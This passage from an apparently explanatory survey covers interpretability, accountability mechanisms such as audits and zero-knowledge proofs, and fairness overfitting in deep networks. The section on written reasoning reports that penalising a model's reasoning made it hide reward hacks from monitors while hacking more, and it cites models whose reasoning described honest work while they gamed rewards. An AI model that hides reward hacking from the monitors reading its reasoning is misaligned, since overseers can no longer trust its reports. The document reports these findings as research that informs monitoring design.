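A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model answer wrongly. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the value of transparency, because reading the circuit revealed a weakness that tests on short lists would have missed.

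Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the network easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day's work. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the best ordinary ones, but they have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones to help explain how the ordinary ones work.

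A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### A language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, has shown that a much less demanding kind of transparency is possible in a large model. Its Steerling-8B, released in 2026, is an eight-billion-parameter language model with a concept bottleneck just before the output. Labelling concepts by hand would have been impractical, so the company built a program that collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and marked these in over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

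No list of concepts can cover everything in a text, so the model also has an unnamed channel u for the remainder. In simplified form, its score for a possible next word y is

Σ_k c_k (e_k · W_y) + u · W_y

where c_k is the strength of concept k, e_k is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and W_y holds the output weights for the word. Because the score is a sum, anyone can read off how much each concept contributed. If "butter" scores 5, it might owe 3 to cooking, 1 to France and 1 to the unnamed remainder. An operator can also turn a concept down and change what the model writes, without retraining it.

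Madsen and colleagues trained the same model designs with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The finished model came within about 10% of the average test scores of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The smaller paired runs are better evidence of how transparency affects performance, since the open models' extra training makes the second comparison hard to interpret.

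Steerling needs much less compute than OpenAI's sparse models partly because it makes less of its computation interpretable. A reader can see that the cooking concept led to "butter", but not how the ordinary transformer, with its billions of weights, detected cooking. By its developer's own measures, the model routed more of its prediction through named concepts as it grew, but an operator looking for deception would still have to worry about whatever remains in u.

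### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

All these methods assume that ordinary training produces a network people cannot understand. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The classic example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped discover that neuron, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had interpreted only about 1.7%. He also retrained the old image model with modern design changes, at the same size and on the same data, and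 found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job.

Others have found similar results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the artificial features that researchers usually extract with a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of only what activates it. For example, one neuron adds the name John in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of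 the time or less.

The most detailed tests are in Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

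Readable neurons are not enough to make a network readable. The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept amount to 320 neurons in every layer for every token, while OpenAI's quotation circuit has nine connections in total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. Within the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

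The connections between a model's readable parts can also mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study strong connections that do nothing useful or even make predictions worse. These arise because many signals share a few channels, and a person reading the weights could mistake them for part of the model's reasoning. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

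Still, if Cammarata is even roughly right, engineers may get much of the transparency they want without giving up any accuracy. The benefits so far are moderate. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

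### Written reasoning as a training target

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to be the easiest form of transparency to achieve, because anyone can read the reasoning. Developers can try to train for it by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward whenever the reasoning contains something suspicious. But a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it.

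Google found out by accident which of these training would favour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce a released model. Over its course:

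- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%
- the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the 26% is the rise in the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often. Dragan and Popa use this example to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

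Even a penalty with a different purpose can have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common penalty for drifting too far from a model's earlier behaviour. Models trained with this penalty still learned to hack the reward, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from its concept scores, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning may give an answer that does not depend on what it wrote. Training on the written reasoning can weaken the connection between the reasoning and the answer.

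### When a simpler model is less accurate and less equal

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can reduce both accuracy and equality, although supporters of readable models often expect them to be fairer because people can see what information they use. In the paper's model, a simple rule groups people who differ in relevant ways and treats them alike.

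Take a small lender with 200 applicants and enough money for 100 loans:

| | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history, steady job | 68 | 12 | 90% |
| Long credit history, no steady job | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Short credit history, steady job | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| Short credit history, no steady job | 5 | 75 | 30% |

A rule that uses only credit history lends to 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, and 80 of the 100 repay. A rule that also uses job status replaces the 20 borrowers who have no steady job with the 20 people who have a short credit history but a steady job. It lends to 73 people in A and 27 in B, and 88 repay. The more complex rule is better for both the lender and group B.

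The simple rule also gives the lender a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with a long history, 82.5% of those in A repay, compared with 70% in B, because fewer people in B have steady jobs. A lender that ignores jobs can therefore improve its predictions by counting membership of B against applicants. Once the lender takes jobs into account, knowing an applicant's group no longer improves its predictions.

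A rule based only on jobs would also solve this example. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, under their assumptions, some more complex rule always beats a simple one on both counts. They assume that fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that predict success, and that group membership adds no information once all the features are known.

The result is a problem for rules like Rudin's one-sentence alternative to COMPAS, which treats every man aged 18 to 20 alike. It matters less for concept bottlenecks or sparse transformers, which can be readable and still take thousands of details into account. The result also compares rules by people's true chances of success, which a complex network trained on biased records is not guaranteed to learn. A short rule at least lets people see which records it relies on.

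### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Rudin's claim about tabular data is the easiest to test. For many different decisions, one team could build the best readable model and another the best opaque one, using the same data and equal time and effort. The models could then be compared on outcomes recorded after both are finished. Equal effort matters because comparing a quickly built readable model with a carefully tuned network would mostly measure the difference in tuning. For decisions like the pneumonia one, the comparison would also have to include what happens when people act on the predictions.

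London's argument needs to be tested in an experiment with people. One group of doctors would get a network's record of performance, another would also get an explanation, and both would try to pick out the cases where the network is wrong. If the explanations did not help, it would be hard to justify giving up any accuracy for them, except where the law or a patient's right to contest a decision requires them. Researchers have already measured understanding in a similar way. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes a study in which chess grandmasters practised on positions that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. The grandmasters got better at AlphaZero's puzzles, but it was hard to tell how fully they understood the ideas.

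To test the claim that ordinary networks are already readable, researchers can replace a model's neurons with simulations based on their written descriptions and measure how much of the model's ability survives. Tigges and colleagues have tried this one neuron at a time. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Replacing thousands of neurons together, in models of increasing size, would show whether the errors stay small or build up. Written reasoning needs a different test, in which engineers plant opportunities to cheat, make sure the answer alone reveals any cheating, and count how often the model cheats without mentioning it.

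## The view that accountability should come first

Some researchers put accountability ahead of the other goals. Because every network makes mistakes and people disagree about which kind of fairness matters, they think the first requirement is that somebody must explain a decision and can be made to correct it if it is wrong. Transparency alone is not enough, since a borrower who can follow every step of a lender's model may still have nobody to complain to when the model is wrong.

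### Who answers to whom

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) treats accountability as a relation between people. It builds on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an organisation accountable when it has an enforceable duty to explain itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the people it has harmed. The forum can question, judge and sometimes penalise the organisation. Setting up this relation requires deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For example, a lender's directors might have to answer to a regulator whenever the gap in error rates between two groups exceeds a fixed limit.

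Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher and one of the paper's authors, had warned in 1996 that computers were weakening this relation. She described four barriers, which the 2022 paper restates for machine learning:

| Barrier | Software in 1996 | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people work on a program that nobody can tell who caused a failure | Separate teams choose the data, train the model and run it, often starting from another company's model |
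| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as inevitable | Developers treat wrong predictions as a normal part of statistics |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which cannot bear blame | People describe the system as intelligent, or point to its guaranteed error rate |
| Ownership without liability | Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for harm | Companies also cite trade secrets to keep auditors out |

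Developers can use even a good accuracy figure to excuse a system's errors. Cooper et al. imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate in tests and in use. When it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say they expected six errors in every hundred cases, even though people decided that six was acceptable. Cooper et al. accuse Northpointe of a similar move when it defended COMPAS on the grounds that different measures of fairness are incompatible. The mathematics was right, but somebody still had to choose which measure the tool would satisfy.

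### Why accountability cannot be a term in the loss

Suppose an engineer wrote A = 1 if somebody has to answer for a network and A = 0 if nobody does, and then trained the network on

L(θ) + λ(1 − A)

Two hospitals could run identical copies of the network, one supervised by a regulator that can fine the hospital and the other unsupervised. Accountability, A, would differ between them even though the parameters θ were the same. Since A does not depend on θ, its gradient is zero, and the extra term would not change any training step. This makes accountability a different kind of goal from fairness, which does depend on the parameters.

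Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, that an algorithm is not a moral or legal agent, so only the organisations that design and use it can be accountable. Engineers can still train a network in a way that leaves evidence for a forum to examine and gives people some means of changing a bad result.

### Documents and internal audits

The simplest evidence is a written record. Raji and colleagues propose an internal audit before release, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They illustrate the audit with an imaginary company that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a smile detector for photo booths.

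In the scoping stage, auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. In the mapping stage, they record who worked on which part, which helps with the problem of many hands, and begin a list of possible failures. A false positive from the screening tool could separate a family, and a false negative could leave a child in danger. How to balance these errors is a question of values, and the company has to state its answer. The auditors then collect documents such as a datasheet describing the training data. The smile detector's datasheet would show that about 78% of the people in the photographs were 45 or younger, which would give the auditors a reason to test the detector on older faces.

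Internal auditors can examine training data and early versions of a model, while outsiders often see only its outputs. But internal auditors are employees of the company they are checking and report mainly to it. Their documents become much more useful when someone outside the company can demand them.

### Training runs that an auditor can replay

An auditor with the data, the code, the starting parameters and the order of the batches could in principle repeat a training run and compare the results. But different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6, and such differences can grow over many steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to control these differences so that a trusted auditor can reproduce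 the run. The auditor still has to see the data and pay for the computation.

Spot checks take less computation. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the parameters at intervals and records which examples the network used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training between them and checks that the results are close to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, and lists designing a version that resists them as an open problem.

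Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a signed log instead. Each entry holds short fingerprints of the parameters before and after an update and of the data used, and depends on the entry before it, so nobody can quietly change an old one. The system also replays a random sample of updates. If it replays each with probability p, its chance of catching at least one of k false updates is roughly

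1 − (1 − p)^k

If each update has a p = 1% chance of being checked, a single false update has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but the chance that 300 false updates all escape is only about 5%. For a language model with two billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the log, which is a weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof.

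### Commitments

Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that the law could hold a company to account without making it publish its code, even if the company refuses to show anyone its model or data. Publishing the code would not be enough, because published code does not show which version the company used for a particular decision.

One tool for accountability is the cryptographic commitment. A lender combines its model with a secret random number, runs both through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the lender cannot find a second model that matches it. If an applicant challenges a refusal, the lender can show a judge the committed model, or prove that the refusal came from it. This shows that the lender applied the same rule to everyone, though the rule may be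 a bad one.

### A fairness proof, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof goes further. It convinces an auditor that a statement about the hidden model is true while revealing nothing else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for language models, which can cover a fairness gap. For a lender it would work like this:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the difference between the model's losses on applicants from groups A and B, and how large a difference is acceptable. The lender translates the model's design and this measure into a list of equations.
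2. The lender commits to the model's parameters.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test applicants.
4. The lender runs the model on them, states the gap, and commits to the numbers that each layer produced.
5. Working back from the last layer to the first, the lender turns each claim about a layer's output into claims about its input and its parameters.
6. The auditor checks that these claims link up, compares the remaining ones with the commitments and the test data, and accepts if the gap is small enough.

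The fifth step uses a method called sumcheck. Suppose the lender has committed to a table of four numbers, 1, 4, 2 and 5, and claims they add up to 12. The formula T(x, y) = 1 + x + 3y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

The lender first adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, 5 + 2x. The auditor checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 7, add up to 12. Next the auditor picks a random x, say 10, where 5 + 2x equals 25. The lender sends T(10, y) = 11 + 3y, and the auditor checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 11 and 14, add up to 25. Finally the auditor picks a random y, say 7, where 11 + 3y equals 32. This reduces the claim about the whole table to the claim that T(10, 7) is 32, which the auditor checks using the commitment.

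A lender who falsely claimed a total of 13 would need a false expression in the first round, such as 5 + 3x. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random x will almost certainly give a wrong value, here 35 instead of 25. The lender then has to keep lying until the last check fails. The real system picks x from more than 10^76 numbers, and a table with a billion entries needs only about 30 rounds. The full protocol also masks the messages so they reveal nothing about the table.

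This proof concerns the gap in losses. The example of the four loan applicants showed that the gap in approvals can be large even when the gap in a smooth measure is small, so the auditor's choice in the first step matters as much as the cryptography.

### Model sizes and overhead

Early proofs worked only for tiny networks. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proved fairness for individuals, meaning that a person's sensitive traits do not change the result. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handled a much larger network by avoiding the need to run it on people's data. It calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups from the network's parameters and public statistics about each group. For example, if the groups' average inputs differ by 0.1 and two layers can multiply a difference by at most 1.5 and 2, the outputs differ by at most 0.3, plus an allowance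 for variation within each group. The limit can be well above the true gap, so a fair model may fail to get a useful certificate.

Other systems prove that training followed the stated procedure. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cover ordinary training of image networks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters.

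| Source | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Individual fairness | 130 | Several minutes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 5.5 minutes |
| *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | One training step on 16 images | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | A limit on the gap between groups | 47 million | 5.7 minutes |
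| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 4.2 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | A chosen measure on one text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |

Checking a proof is usually much faster than producing one, often taking less than a second, but proving a long training run requires many proofs. At 22 minutes a step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about five months to prove. Liang and colleagues avoid this by testing only the finished model, so their proof does not show how the lender trained it. For models with just over a billion parameters, they report 41 to 59 seconds per text, so comparing 1,000 applicants, each with a separate text, would take about 14 hours. A complete audit could take longer, because they calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of each operation on artificial inputs.

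The proofs need not make a model much less accurate. They require whole-number arithmetic, which can spoil training if the rounding is crude, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that better rounding improved accuracy by up to 11% and left little or no overall loss of accuracy. The main drawback of this kind of accountability is the computing time it requires.

### Certified but bad

A valid proof can still certify a harmful model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model to pass. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but the audit data did not represent later use. Six of the nine published certification schemes the paper examined were at least partly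 vulnerable.

Proofs of training have a similar weakness. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that a trainer who picks the random starting point can bias the model while carrying out every step correctly. They prove instead that the finished model is close to the best possible one, but this works only for convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, which is not true of deep networks. Proofs of training also can't make up for bad data. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed an audit of its calibration.

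Luck and colleagues prove that if the audit data are independent of the model and its training data, a model that passes will also have the certified property among new people from the same population, within a small margin. Liang and colleagues require the company to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the data, which helps keep the data independent of the model. The auditor has to keep collecting fresh data, because the company learns from each audit.

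Defenders of accountability can also reply that a certificate is meant to establish which model a company used, so that the company cannot deny it later, and not to replace somebody who answers for the model. In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own national data. Together they changed what the algorithm predicted and cut their measure of the bias by 84%. But this depended on the company's willingness to cooperate. For a range of such harms, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault. The makers of the tumour detector could then no longer escape liability by saying they had expected six errors in a hundred.

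### Recourse for people the model refuses

A right to notice and review, such as Colorado's, lets a refused applicant challenge a decision. Recourse gives the applicant something to do about it: a feasible change, such as paying off a debt, that would reverse the decision. Unlike accountability as a whole, recourse depends on the network's parameters, so engineers can train for it. In simplified form, the loss for one applicant becomes

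ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ℓ(max over δ in Δ(x) of f(x + δ), 1)

where Δ(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make. It includes a smaller debt but not a younger age. The second term is large when even the best of these changes would leave the applicant with a low score.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much the best model relies on things people cannot change. Take 1,000 invented applicants:

| | Applicants | Share who repay |
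|---|---|---|
| No past default, low debt | 400 | 90% |
| No past default, high debt | 200 | 40% |
| Past default, low debt | 200 | 45% |
| Past default, high debt | 200 | 20% |

The most accurate rule approves only the first row and is correct for 75% of applicants, but the 400 people with a past default cannot get a loan whatever they do. A rule that approves everyone with low debt has an accuracy of 73%, and everyone it refuses can qualify by reducing their debt. In 2021 Alexis Ross, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani reported that models trained with an objective of this kind could guarantee recourse with high probability without sacrificing accuracy.

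Those figures describe applicants before they act on the advice. Suppose the 200 people in the second row pay off their debts and get loans. If having less debt makes them as reliable as the people in the first row, 180 repay, so the lender is right about 180 of them, up from 120 when it refused them all. If high debt was only a sign of some other problem, 80 repay and 120 default. Hidde Fokkema, Damien Garreau and Tim van Erven showed in 2023 that recourse can often increase errors, because it moves people into the range where their outcomes are hardest to predict. A lender therefore needs to know which features cause repayment, and can rarely learn that from past records alone.

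Retraining the network can also undermine recourse. An applicant may spend a year paying off a debt on the lender's advice and then be refused by a newer version. Recourse is useful in such cases only if the lender has to honour its advice.

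## Whether fairness training works in deep networks

A deep network can meet a fairness goal on its training data and still treat new people unequally, which researchers call fairness overfitting. When that happens, engineers may lose accuracy and gain little or no fairness. Most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that a network trained to be fair will be fair.

### Why a penalty can stop working

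A large enough network can memorise all 2,000 cases in the loan example. It then makes no errors in either group, so the equalised-odds gap on the training data is zero. Among new applicants, the same network might find 90% of the people in A who would repay and only 70% of those in B. A penalty calculated on the training data stays at zero whatever the value of λ, so it cannot reduce this gap.

The problem affects every objective based on errors or losses, since a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group. Demographic parity is an exception, as Veldanda and colleagues point out. If a network memorises the loan records, its approval rates still differ by 30 percentage points between groups, so a penalty can still reduce the gap. But the network may learn to equalise approval rates only on its training data.

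### Chest X-rays

Cherepanova and colleagues gave an early warning in 2021. They trained a network on 80% of a set of 223,413 chest X-rays to detect five conditions, and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. These are the gaps between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions:

| Training method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
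|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Two of the three penalties left a larger test gap than ordinary training did. When the researchers applied the penalties to the validation images instead of the training images, all three did. They concluded that the network had overfitted the fairness goals.

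However, the test set had only 234 images, about 105 of which showed women. If 15 of those women had a given condition, the measured AUC of a network with a true AUC of 0.8 would typically be off by about 0.07 by chance. Comparisons between methods are less noisy because every network was tested on the same images, but the gaps in the last column are still too uncertain to rank the methods.

The validation set had about 45,000 images, and no gap on it exceeded 0.011. Radiologists labelled the test images specially, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Even so, the validation results suggest that the ordinary network had little difference between the sexes to correct, and that two of the penalties reduced performance. The average AUC was about 0.75 with ordinary training, 0.74 with the equalised-odds penalty, 0.73 with the demographic parity penalty and 0.77 with the equal-loss penalty.

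### Faces

The face recognition experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues show fairness overfitting more clearly. The test set had 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who did not appear in the training data. An ordinary network recognised 94.9% of the photographs of men and 90.7% of those of women.

One method, meant to help women, trained the network to separate different women's faces more widely. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of other people, because accuracy for women fell to 85.7%. Penalizing the difference between men's and women's losses also improved fairness on the training data but hardly changed the gap for people outside it.

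Training the network against an adversary that predicts a person's sex from the network's features had mixed results. One version narrowed the gap from 4.6 to 1.8 points but lowered accuracy for both sexes. Another version widened the gap to 8.4 points.

A much cruder method, randomly swapping the names on 30% of the men's training pictures, did better. It raised accuracy for women by 0.8 points and narrowed the gap from 4.6 to 3 points. Flipping labels on the X-rays gave erratic results. Flipping 1% of the women's labels lowered the average AUC for men from 0.816 to 0.700, but flipping 5% lowered it only to 0.745. More label errors should not do less damage, so this is another sign of how noisy the X-ray results are.

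### Fairness for one trait at the expense of another

A penalty on the gap between men and women does nothing to protect other groups. Suppose a network is tested on equal numbers of four kinds of people:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 90% | 90% |
| Older men | 90% | 80% |
| Young women | 80% | 90% |
| Older women | 80% | 80% |

The gap between the sexes falls from 10 points to zero, and overall accuracy stays at 85%. But a 10-point gap opens between younger and older people. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

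Cherepanova and colleagues found signs in both experiments that training to narrow the gap between the sexes can widen gaps between other groups. On X-rays, the equal-loss penalty was the only one that narrowed the average test gap between the sexes, but it widened the gaps between age groups for one lung condition. This result is weak because splitting 234 images by age leaves very few in each group. The face experiment gives better evidence: on a separate set of photographs labelled by race, the training meant to help women lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces. The ordinary network had already done worst on Asian faces and best on Indian ones, so the gap between them grew by 2 points.

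Engineers could add age and race to the penalty, but two sexes, five age bands and four races make 40 groups. Some would have very few training examples, which would make fairness overfitting more likely.

### Network size and regularisation

If memorisation disables the penalty, the penalty should work better in small networks than in large ones. Veldanda and colleagues tested this with MinDiff, the penalty that compares whole distributions of scores. Their networks judged from a photograph whether a celebrity was blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed blond men far more often than blond women.

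The researchers varied the width of the network, meaning the number of channels in its first block. Networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit the training data perfectly. These are averages over ten runs:

| Width | Penalty weight λ | Test error | Gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.7% | 48.8 points |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| 64 | 0 | 5.0% | 42.5 points |
| 64 | 1.5 | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

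In the small network, the penalty raised the error by 0.7 points and narrowed the gap by about 12 points. In the large network, it raised the error by 0.4 points and changed the gap by less than the margin of error.

The penalty can work in a large network if something stops the network from fitting its data perfectly. Techniques that do this are called regularisation. One is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise. Another, flooding, replaces the ordinary loss L with

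|L − b| + b

where b is a small number that the engineer chooses. With b = 0.1 and L = 0.06, the new loss is 0.14. Lowering L any further would raise the new loss, so gradient descent pushes L back up towards 0.1. The network keeps making some mistakes on its training data, and the penalty keeps a gap to work on.

Veldanda and colleagues then adjusted each network's thresholds to limit the gap to 10 points. Under that limit, the large network had an error of 5.8% without the penalty and 6.1% with it. Adding early stopping or flooding to the penalty reduced the error to 4.7%, lower than the 5.0% the ordinary network had with no limit on its gap. Part of this improvement probably came from the regularisation, which often helps ordinary networks. On a second data set, of birds against land or water backgrounds, flooding helped only a little and early stopping did better, so engineers have to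 search for the right technique each time.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another remedy is to apply the fairness goal to a part of the network too small to memorise the data. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a whole network in the ordinary way, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with a fairness penalty. The last layer has about 1,000 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the whole network.

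The retraining used 6,276 celebrity photographs, with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, other men and other women. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and accuracy is weighted.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 91.4% | 0.0 points | 49.9 points |
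| Last layer only | 91.3% | 30.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 10.0 points | 20.7 points |
| Last layer, with penalty | 90.1% | 17.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 89.2% | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

The first row shows fairness overfitting, with no gap in training but a 50-point gap on new photographs. The full method removed 39 points of that gap and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Retraining on balanced data without a penalty achieved about three-quarters of the improvement with about a quarter of the accuracy loss.

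The method depends on the frozen layers already having learned something useful about small groups. To check this, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of the photographs and placed it on a grey background. The ordinary network classified only 27% of its worst-served group correctly in the original test photographs. After they retrained its last layer on 428 hair-only images, it classified 86% of its worst-served group correctly in other hair-only images. Evidently, the earlier layers could recognise hair colour in every group, but the last layer had been combining their signals badly. However, classifying hair on a plain background is easier, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

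Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) change even less of the network in *FairFLRep*. They look for the individual weights that contribute most to unfair results on data the network has not seen, and adjust only those. They report fairer results than earlier repair methods, with accuracy preserved, on four image and four tabular data sets.

### Small groups and fairness overfitting

Fairness generalises worse than accuracy, partly because fairness gaps depend on the smallest groups. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for the error rate. They therefore train the network to meet a larger margin, meaning to answer more confidently, where examples are scarce. The required margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of an adjusted number of examples, so a class with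 one-sixteenth the adjusted number gets twice the margin. They also add to the margin for the smaller group within each class.

On the celebrity photographs, the violation of equalised odds with a standard fairness method was 6.7% in training and 20.3% on test data. With the new margins, it was 5.3% and 2.8%. Deng and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using test results, which makes these figures optimistic, but the advantage persisted when they repeated training 20 times.

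Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, worked out how large the problem can be. They define the overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. For demographic parity, if the group sizes are fixed, one of their results says that it is at most

(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)) × √(nI/2)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of training examples in each group and n is the total. I is the mutual information between the network's parameters and the people in the training data, which measures how much the parameters reveal about those people. It is zero if the network would have come out the same whoever was in the sample.

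With I = 1, the limit is about 6 percentage points when each group has 1,000 people, and about 33 points when one has 1,900 and the other has 100. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the number of examples in the smallest combination of group and label. The smallest combination is the 200 people in B who repaid in the loan data, and the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images in the celebrity photographs.

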